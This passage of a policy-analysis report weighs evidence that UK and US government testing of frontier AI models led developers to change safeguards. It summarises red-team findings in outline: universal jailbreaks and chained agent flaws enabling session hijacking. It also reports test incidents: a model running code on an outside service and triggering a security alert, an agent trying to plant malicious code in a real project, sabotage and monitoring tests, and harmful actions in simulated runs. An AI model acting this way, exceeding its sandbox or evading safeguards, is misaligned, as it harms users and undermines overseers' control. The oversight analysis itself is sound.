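The April answer makes a causal claim, that findings "lead to" changes, but a redundant finding can also lead to changes. The April answer also omits some of the detail in the March answer. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose models the institute has tested, but doesn't identify which of them changed anything.

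### When ministers will name a model

The government usually declines to answer questions about particular models. When asked in January 2026 whether four companies had supplied their latest models, it refused to give a "running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and added that the institute aims to publish results where it can, according to Parallel Parliament.

It gave much the same reply about Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. An MP asked whether the institute had assessed Grok for harms before launch. In *Grok*, on 10 February, Narayan (2026) declined to say, but wrote that the institute "actively works with labs to improve safeguards" once someone has identified a vulnerability. On 5 March, Narayan (2026) also declined to answer a later question about what information his department held on any such assessment. Because the replies don't disclose whether the institute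 assessed Grok, the public can't use them to check whether its work improved safeguards in this case.

In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that many of these images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Dodds's criticism was fair as an argument about the voluntary system as a whole, but it is poor evidence about testing because the government has never said whether the institute tested Grok.

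The refusal has exceptions. In the same session Narayan confirmed that the institute had engaged with Anthropic over its Mythos model before deployment, and he praised the institute for engaging with "all the frontier companies". This looks like selective disclosure, with ministers naming models when it makes the institute look good. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had already made its cooperation public, so there was no secret to protect. An outsider should not take "no running commentary" as evidence that a test did or did not happen.

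Ministers' general claims also tend to become narrower under questioning. When Charlie Maynard asked in July whether Britain saw all the models or only some, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that he did not know about the first generation, but that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among recent ones from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The earlier phrase "all the frontier companies" now covered three companies, and Narayan had introduced the word "core" without defining it. In August he described the institute's coverage to Reuters as "almost every" frontier model from Western companies.

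### American officials claim less

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced that it would give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", according to a press report reposted on longform.social. The plan left open whether the companies would act on the feedback.

Later statements are about the centre's standing. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson saying that Fall, as the new director, would help ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". The most relevant testimony to Congress came from outside the centre. At a House hearing on 14 January 2026, a congressman who wanted to write the centre into law questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios replied that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources"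 and that it struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, according to FedScoop. The centre's own directors had little chance to testify that year because they left so quickly.

This reticence does not mean that CAISI changes nothing. A British minister gains by saying that testing alters models, because the claim justifies both the institute and the decision not to legislate. An American official who said the same might seem to be regulating companies, which the administration says it does not want to do. The two governments could have equal influence and still talk about it differently. The Commerce Department did intervene openly over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, but it used export controls, a power that the testers do not have.

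### Five questions for an official's claim

Some of these statements deserve more weight than others, and five questions help to sort them:

- Does it name a model?
- Does it name a change?
- Does it say when the change happened?
- Did the speaker see the evidence?
- Is there a penalty for misleading the audience?

The first three measure how easily someone could show that the claim is false, and the other two concern the speaker. The table includes a June statement in the House of Lords, which came under heavier questioning than the rest.

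| Statement | Model? | Change? | When? | Saw the evidence? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan, written answer, 27 March 2026 | No, two companies | No | "Prior to release" | Had access to findings | Yes |
| Narayan, written answer, 28 April 2026 | No, three companies | No | "Before deployment" | Had access to findings | Yes |
| Minister in the Lords, 16 June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | Tests before launch, no date | Had access to findings | Yes |
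| Narayan to MPs, 8 July 2026 | "Core" models of three companies | No | Tests before deployment, no date | Had access to findings | Yes |
| Kratsios to Congress, 14 January 2026 | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Commerce spokesperson on Fall | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

None of these officials identified a specific change. The two who came closest to naming models were discussing tests. Two written answers mention changes or repairs, but without naming a model.

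The phrase "had access to findings" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. To know whether testing had changed a model, a minister would need the institute's report of the flaw, proof that the developer fixed it, and some idea of what the developer already knew. The report is easy to get because the institute is part of the government, but proof of the fix is harder to get. If Maynard was right that UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration, even an official who had read every file on that model might have had to take OpenAI's word for what it shipped. Evidence of what a developer already knew is in the developer's own records. The institute's staff talk to developers' engineers and may have a good sense of what they knew, but no minister has claimed to know this.

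Britain's Ministerial Code expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign, and knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime. Press statements carry no comparable risk. But a penalty only deters claims that someone could show to be false, and it would be very hard to prove that a change was not "tangible". The penalties therefore support only the minimum content of the British answers, which is that the institute reported weaknesses and that at least OpenAI and Anthropic acted on some of them before a launch. Both claims are very probably true, because a minister would be foolish to invent them when both companies could contradict him.

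It supports little beyond that, because Narayan has a policy to defend. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had seen "no reason to suggest" that the institute's design needed reform. In the same exchange, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, reminded him of a December 2025 report in which testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The report is consistent with his account, since a developer can strengthen a safeguard that a determined tester still defeats, but "tangible changes" should not be taken to mean that the safeguards withstand attack.

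Officials are more believable when they admit something that weakens their own case. Narayan did this when he conceded that Britain's access is "very tenuous" and that it cannot stop a release, and there is little reason to doubt either concession. But both are about access and power, and he has made no comparable admission about influence, such as an example of a finding that a developer rejected.

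### The question in the Lords

On 16 June a peer asked whether the minister would now give UK AISI the power to delay or prevent a model's launch. The peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway.

If there had been a repair, this was an obvious moment to mention it. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. She then described the government's advice to British companies and regulators on protecting themselves, and defended the existing regulators. She did not dispute the peer's account. When another member asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing a separate, much-discussed jailbreak, she answered that the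 institute gives developers feedback and publishes findings so that people can address the risks.

How much her silence should count depends on how freely she could speak. Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that the institute's findings had led to a notable repair, and a 40% chance that a minister who knew of one would have mentioned it under this pressure. Her silence should lower the first estimate to about 38%. If confidentiality would have kept her quiet 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be nearer the truth, because the US government had forced both models offline four days earlier and a British minister had diplomatic reasons to say as little as possible.

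### What Parliament's committees obtained

Parliament has focused more on whether the institute gets models than on what happens after it does. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused and to publish its reasons. The answers of early 2026 withheld even the names of developers that had cooperated.

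Narayan's assurance in July that the institute had evaluated all the core models seemed to settle the older complaint. But in September, reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from the institute. According to Kelly, this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

At the July session, the minister made his admission about stopping models and offered to provide further detail on the evaluations. Maynard asked about access, the completeness of the tests and the power to stop a launch. He did not ask what any developer had changed as a result, and Narayan did not say.

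The committee then had trouble reaching the institute. In a letter on 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne, gave the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, until 15 September to propose a date when Parliament was sitting. Byrne also wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) enclosed an article he had written for the Times and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, but he did not discuss testing.

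By then the committee had a new name and a wider remit, and it had made its invitation public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced on 22 September that the committee had invited the institute as well as the four companies. De Zoete appeared on 13 October, about three months after the first request. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) puts him last, alongside two senior civil servants and an hour after the companies' policy chiefs.

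That order was useful because the MPs asked the companies how they work with the institute before questioning the institute. Two accounts of the same relationship, given on the same afternoon, are harder to coordinate than a joint press release, although the companies and the institute had three weeks' notice. Byrne's summary, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), was that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". He did not mention any evidence that a test had changed a model.

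The inquiry's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of any power to halt a deployment. The report does not contradict Narayan's claim that findings lead to changes, because a developer with no duty to act on a warning may still act on it. But it does show that MPs who had questioned the minister and the director were unwilling to rely on that claim.

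In her letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah had meanwhile asked how confident the government was that developers' own evaluations before release are robust, a question that comes closer to the missing baseline. She requested a reply by 18 September. Any answer would be awkward, because the institute's findings are more likely to be redundant if the companies test their models thoroughly. If they don't, the findings probably matter more, but so does the case for compulsory testing, which Narayan has resisted.

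### What Congress asked

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the most precise question about recorded changes. On 3 August they sent nine questions to six senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. They asked which agencies evaluate models and make decisions about them, and what part CAISI plays. They also asked about model changes that the government had demanded from a developer, "formally or informally", and how the government records such demands under federal records law.

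A full answer would be better evidence than anything British ministers have said. A dated demand would show that an official asked for a particular change, and it could be compared with the released model. It still might not show that testing caused the change, since officials can make demands for other reasons. The answer would also miss changes that a developer made after hearing a finding without a demand.

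Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI. He asked why the White House had removed two directors, why the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why its reports had been blocked. The documents matter most here because an agreement might show what a developer had promised to do with a finding. Most of his other questions were about Chinese models. He cited an assessment of one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, that CAISI and UK AISI had published together in July, so the June halt to the centre's reports had not been total.

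The senators wanted a reply within 30 days and Khanna wanted one by 1 September. All six were in the minority party and could not compel an answer. About a week after both deadlines, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the rules for its voluntary tests, although the senators had asked for the public process behind its decisions. Senator Budd, a Republican, had no more visible success. More than four months after his letter, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

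## Weighing what developers say they changed

Developers, unlike any minister, have described specific changes to their safeguards. The fullest accounts are posts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025 about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The companies' system cards include shorter accounts. These are better evidence of influence than anything ministers have told Parliament, but the companies were describing their own conduct and chose what to include.

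### The accounts of September 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers two separate pieces of work. In the American one, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

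UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again, with meetings about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules against users, and some to further training of its safety classifiers. OpenAI wrote that it "triaged" the reports, but did not say that all of them led to changes.

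Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks. Both government bodies tested several versions before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. In most of the five examples Anthropic gave, it patched the weakness or improved its detection of disguised requests. But it wrote that one universal jailbreak "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness.

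Anthropic's statement that a finding led it to redesign a safeguard is the strongest in either post. Companies will patch almost any reported flaw because patches usually take little work, but a redesign takes engineers away from other projects, so Anthropic must have thought the finding was serious. However, it did not say when it made the change or which model first benefited, and it may already have been planning a new design. It also credited most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which government. The post therefore supports the claim that government testing changed a safeguard, but it does not show whether UK AISI or CAISI was responsible.

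### What the system cards add

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, 17 July, contains the most clearly dated link between a finding and a launch. UK AISI began testing on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing. The findings and patches therefore came before the launch, but the institute had not finished checking the updated system by then.

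OpenAI's September post covers GPT-5 too, without saying which fixes went into that model.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its system card included separate sections on CAISI's and UK AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability. According to the technology news site The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Charlie Maynard complained about this gap in the Commons.

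OpenAI was franker in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. OpenAI launched the model even though the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

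OpenAI reports other government results in that card without connecting them to any change in the model, its safeguards or the launch. UK AISI found that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute also tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research and how easily other systems could monitor it. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

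OpenAI may still have considered the results. The sabotage tests were mostly reassuring, and reassuring results require no change. A worrying result about a model's abilities may only confirm the level of protection the developer has already chosen. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the category that triggers its stronger safeguards, but readers cannot tell whether the institute's tests contributed to that decision.

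The card also describes one large change without naming a cause. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, while somewhat hindering legitimate users. A company might well respond this way after testers repeatedly defeated its safeguards. But in its summary, OpenAI attributed the change to "adaptive attacks" in general and did not mention UK AISI. The stricter blocking could be the institute's largest effect on GPT-5.6, or unrelated to the institute.

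By September 2026 the wording was vaguer still. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI linked the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques. As evidence of the improvement, it cited offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". Government testers could have done most of that external testing or none of it. Anthropic's account of its Fable 5 classifier is harder to use for a different reason. The US government had by then imposed export controls, so testing was not the only pressure on the company.

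### Before or after launch, patch or redesign

The table sorts the changes that the two companies, or reporters, have connected to a government finding.

| Change | Who found the flaw | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | After launch | Patch |
| OpenAI: seven universal jailbreaks, ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | Before launch | Patches |
| OpenAI: other reports, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Mostly undated, around two launches | Product, enforcement and classifier changes |
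| Anthropic: universal jailbreak that exposed a class of weakness | CAISI, UK AISI or both | Undated | Redesign |
| Anthropic: other weaknesses in its classifiers | CAISI, UK AISI or both | Undated, some after launch | Patches and better detection |
| The Decoder: universal jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Unclear | Several updates, final version unchecked |
| OpenAI: universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Before launch | Mitigations for specific jailbreaks |

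CAISI had access to ChatGPT Agent before launch, which helped its team learn how the system worked, but it found the two flaws in the version the public was already using. Fixing them therefore cannot be evidence that testing changed the launch. The fix did shorten the time users were exposed, which is a real benefit for a product that can log in to other websites as its user.

The seven jailbreaks in the July card and the "more than a dozen" reports in the September post probably overlap, so adding them would probably count some findings twice. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how many fixes came after July either, because one jailbreak could have taken several reports to describe.

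No company said in these accounts that a government finding had delayed a release, narrowed access or removed a feature. The changes they describe are all to safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its work with UK AISI was not tied to an individual launch. When testing runs continuously, a fix made in June goes into whatever the company ships in July, so a finding may never conflict with a launch date.

It is less clear how much the silence about release dates should count. A company that had delayed a launch for safety reasons could look careful by saying so, but it would also reveal its plans to competitors and admit that the product had not been ready. The silence is weak evidence that government findings did not change those dates, and it is weaker still for delays of a few days.

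### Would anyone else have found the flaws?

Neither company said directly whether it would have made the same fixes without the government testers, but their accounts contain some clues.

The CAISI fix offers the best clue to whether government testing finds flaws that others miss. Unless a later update introduced the two flaws, they were in the product when OpenAI launched it. OpenAI and several cybersecurity organisations had tested the agent before launch, so they had presumably missed them. Someone else might have found the flaws a week after CAISI did, but this is still the government finding that is hardest to dismiss as redundant. It came too late to affect the launch, which is awkward for the governments' case.

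The ChatGPT Agent card allows a rough comparison between private testers and UK AISI, which found seven universal jailbreaks before launch. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each of those or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some but not all layers of protection. UK AISI's jailbreaks look more serious, but OpenAI did not say whether any of the specialists had found the same ones. The specialists also worked through an early version of the product's web page, whereas UK AISI could also read OpenAI's internal policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring models.

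This privileged access makes it more likely that the institute found things nobody else would have, and so that it influenced the safeguards. But real attackers don't have this access, so the findings are less urgent and acting on them probably protected the public less. OpenAI itself wrote that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to find.

Anthropic gave its government testers a list of vulnerabilities it had already documented, which should have reduced duplicate reports of known flaws. It also ran public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic argued that bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams find subtler problems. This general argument is plausible, but Anthropic did not apply it to the jailbreak that led to the redesign.

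By 2026 OpenAI was giving similar access to private testers. For GPT-5.6, four organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and could read the monitoring model's reasoning. OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. It also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded 10% of the time against the early safeguards, and OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero.

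UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. This is the strongest public evidence that its findings do not merely duplicate those of other testers, although OpenAI did not publish the order of the tests or say whether a private tester had reported any of the same jailbreaks.

The speed with which the institute found jailbreaks also limits how much the fixes improved safety. If testers can find a new universal jailbreak in hours, many will remain after the reported ones are repaired, and the launched model may be only slightly safer than it would have been without the fixes. Anthropic's redesign improved safety more, if it worked, because it was meant to remove a whole class of weakness.

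### Admissions that cost something

A company benefits from looking responsible, especially when governments are deciding whether to regulate it, and is reluctant to admit flaws. Its claims are therefore more credible when they go against its interests, because it would have little reason to make them if they were false.

Some invented probabilities show how much more one developer statement can count as evidence than another. Suppose a company would write "testers found weaknesses and we fixed them" 80% of the time if that was an accurate summary, and 40% of the time if it was badly exaggerated. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who was 50% sure the summary was accurate should become 67% sure. Suppose the company would write "testers broke our safeguards in every round and expect to do so again" 20% of the time if that was true, and 1% of the time if it was false. The ratio is 20, so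 a reader who was 50% sure should become 95% sure.

The extra belief applies only to the part of a statement that makes the developer look bad. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is very good evidence that UK AISI defeated the safeguards, because no company would invent that. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's mitigations were effective, because that claim makes OpenAI look good. Similarly, OpenAI's admission in the September post that an attacker could have impersonated ChatGPT Agent's users deserves the extra belief, but the one-day fix does not, because any company would be glad to publish that.

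The timing of an admission also matters, because a company risks fairly little by admitting a flaw it has already fixed, and doing so advertises how quickly it responds. Most of the admissions in the two posts are of this kind. In the GPT-5.6 card, however, OpenAI disclosed a problem it had not solved.

The most direct evidence of influence would be a company's admission that it would have launched with a flaw if the government had not found it. OpenAI came close when it wrote that outside experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss", but "might" weakens the statement, and the statement covers outside experts in general, including private ones. OpenAI was a little more specific when it said that finding the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent "required innovation from CAISI", which implies that ordinary testing would not have been enough.

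Neither company named a government finding that it had disputed, rejected or left unaddressed for commercial reasons. There may have been none. But a company that acted on a third of the findings could publish a list of successes much like that of a company that acted on nearly all of them, so the posts can show that some findings led to changes but not how often.

### What the institute's endorsement adds

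UK AISI published a short post the same day, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The post welcomed the two companies' accounts, referred readers to them and said that the testing had benefited from in-depth access to models, but it did not vouch for any particular change.

The endorsement makes invention less likely, because the institute knew what it had reported to each company and would have taken a foolish risk by promoting an account its own staff knew to be false. It is weaker evidence against exaggeration. The institute depends on the companies for access and shares the credit, so it had little reason to object to a generous description. The three posts appeared on the same day and were clearly coordinated, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

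The most favourable judgment attributed to the institute appears in OpenAI's post, which says UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards "substantially strengthened" over the collaboration. By the end, evading all of them took sophisticated methods and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. The institute did not repeat this in its own post, but it did not correct it either.

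Even if UK AISI had published that judgment itself, it would have been comparing the safeguards in August with those in May. OpenAI was working on them throughout those months, with its own staff and private testers, and reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. The institute is well placed to say that the safeguards improved, but much less so to say how good they would have been without its help.

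### A comparison from medicine

Researchers have checked company statements against a government's confidential findings in at least one other field, drug regulation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" giving its reasons. For many years these letters were mostly confidential, so investors and patients relied on what the company chose to announce.

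Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared FDA letters with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, published in the BMJ. They studied all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these into 7 subject areas and 64 narrower ones, and looked for matches. A letter that faulted a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing would count as three statements, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

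The companies' press releases left out most of what the FDA told them, matching 93 of the letters' 687 statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and another 13 press releases matched nothing in the letter, so in 24 cases the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Companies were more open about practical consequences. Press releases disclosed the call for a new clinical trial in 19 of the 32 cases where a letter made one. But seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one press release mentioned this.

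*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later study of an earlier stage in the process, found even less disclosure. It examined 103 letters in which the FDA had refused to begin a full review. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and about 5% of the reasons in them. Companies with shares traded in the US disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35. Duties to shareholders may explain much of that gap, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they published their September 2025 posts.

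The FDA has since released many of the letters itself, though not steadily. In July 2025 it published more than 200, but Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that these concerned drugs the agency had later approved and that most were already public. The September release was more useful because it added 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and the FDA promised to publish new letters promptly. In *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warned drug companies that readers could now check company statements against the regulator's own reasons.

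Despite the promise, the agency suspended publication of the letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, then posted 14 more in July, according to Fierce Biotech. In August, Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher who studies the policy, said that without the letters other drug developers must rely on company statements that "may be accurate but are, unsurprisingly, selective" (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). By 12 November, the disclosures appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

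The comparison suggests that companies describing a regulator's confidential findings tend to omit most of them, sometimes including the most alarming. It would be wrong to assume that AI developers also disclose 14% of findings, because their incentives differ. An FDA letter blocks a sale, so a drug company has reason to play it down, whereas an AI developer that has fixed a flaw has reason to publicize the fix and may be tempted to give the government too much credit. The BMJ study measured omission, so it offers little evidence about exaggerated credit. The researchers could count omissions because they worked at the FDA and had every letter, but outsiders have no complete list of UK AISI's or CAISI's findings.

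## Leaks, anonymous briefings and records requests

Without a full list of the testers' findings, outsiders learn what happens inside the process only when someone speaks without permission or a lawsuit forces a government to search its records.

Leaks, anonymous briefings and records requests can supply facts that ministers and companies leave out. A dated email might show whether the testers' report arrived before the developer settled its safeguards. An insider might describe an argument over whether a weakness was serious enough to hold a model back. Probably only an insider would reveal that a company read a finding and launched the model anyway, because the company would look careless and the government depends on it for access to its models.

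The best-known leaks of September 2026 were about something else, namely which government got to see a model first.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, at the start of that month. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had already announced that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

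*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, in which "people familiar with the matter" said that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the report. But by 25 September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had confirmed the central fact, that the institute lacked access to the model.

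The reason was less clear. Anthropic had also limited the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations after a government review, but UK AISI had still been able to test it, as Ticong pointed out. One possible explanation is the institute's cyber testing in July, when an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, and it might have withheld the next model for the same reason. Nobody involved has said so publicly, and a likelier explanation appeared two weeks later.

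### The request to let US agencies go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an unnamed senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, "because they're American companies", and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan also reports that Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet.

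The unnamed official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is harder to accept, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its launch and, Jones reported, tested OpenAI's Astra the week it was released. Either American agencies had finished with both models first, or the policy was newer and less strict than the official suggested.

Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly understood the request to cover these too, but neither company confirmed whether the institute had seen them.

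On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Telegraph's story was about permission and does not show that either company has since handed over a model. On 13 October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unresolved whether the unpublished American testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

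This evidence is about access, but it bears directly on influence in one way. If UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before launch, it could not have sent Anthropic a finding from that model in time to change it. Earlier findings might still have helped. In a newer Anthropic assessment that Ticong described, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute's July incident may have contributed to that improvement, but Anthropic was reviewing its own security tests at the same time.

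The September reports give no information about changes to the models that the institute did test. Officials' alarm at losing access shows that they valued it, but they might value it just as much for advance warning of new hacking abilities, even if their testing never led a developer to change a safeguard. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would review these models, which is a worry about Britain's standing as much as about safety. The American request suggests that the White House can influence developers by asking, which it could do without testing anything.

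### The Protect Democracy records

The rules for American testing are also secret. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four US agencies for the text of the voluntary testing framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the framework. It used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued for the records on 1 September.

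Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official who told reporters in August that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". In its proposed court order, the group asked for a completed search by 15 September and every releasable record by the end of that month.

By 15 September the White House science office had released the first records, 132 pages that the AI critic Gary Marcus posted online. Officials had blacked out nearly all of them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could report only that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The release was unusually fast. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First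 Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies and released nothing, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The fullest account is on a little-known news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and it described each of them in an index without revealing the contents:

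- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI labs, totalling 46 pages and dated from 25 June to 17 September, which identified the "trusted partners" that could have a model before its release.

This index is more useful than the 132 blacked-out pages. Testing might change who gets access to a model, and in this legal document the government acknowledges that it was telling developers which organisations it had cleared. It started doing this five weeks before it finished the framework. However, the government can clear a customer without a test result. It also said that it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to it. If the companies supplied those lists and officials approved every name, the government did not change who got access. The number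 of names officials struck off would be a good measure of the government's influence, but it is not public.

The government gave several grounds for secrecy, including trade secrets, legal advice and "grave damage to national security". FOIA's national security exemption covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, part of the framework is classified, or the government classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

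If Protect Democracy wins its suit, it might learn whether the government promises to report its findings to developers and whether developers promise to respond. Even a complete victory would not reveal the findings themselves. The group said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks, and its suit does not name the National Security Agency or CAISSI, which do the measuring and testing.

Anonymous sources have so far disclosed more about the framework than the lawsuit has. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three who said in early August that the White House would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites others who said that it excludes open models, which anyone can download, and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. They also said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

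### Grading a leak

Intelligence services grade a source and its information separately. Under the Admiralty code, which NATO members use, analysts grade the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. Newspaper readers can't check an anonymous source's record, but they can use what the story discloses to grade the source and the information more roughly.

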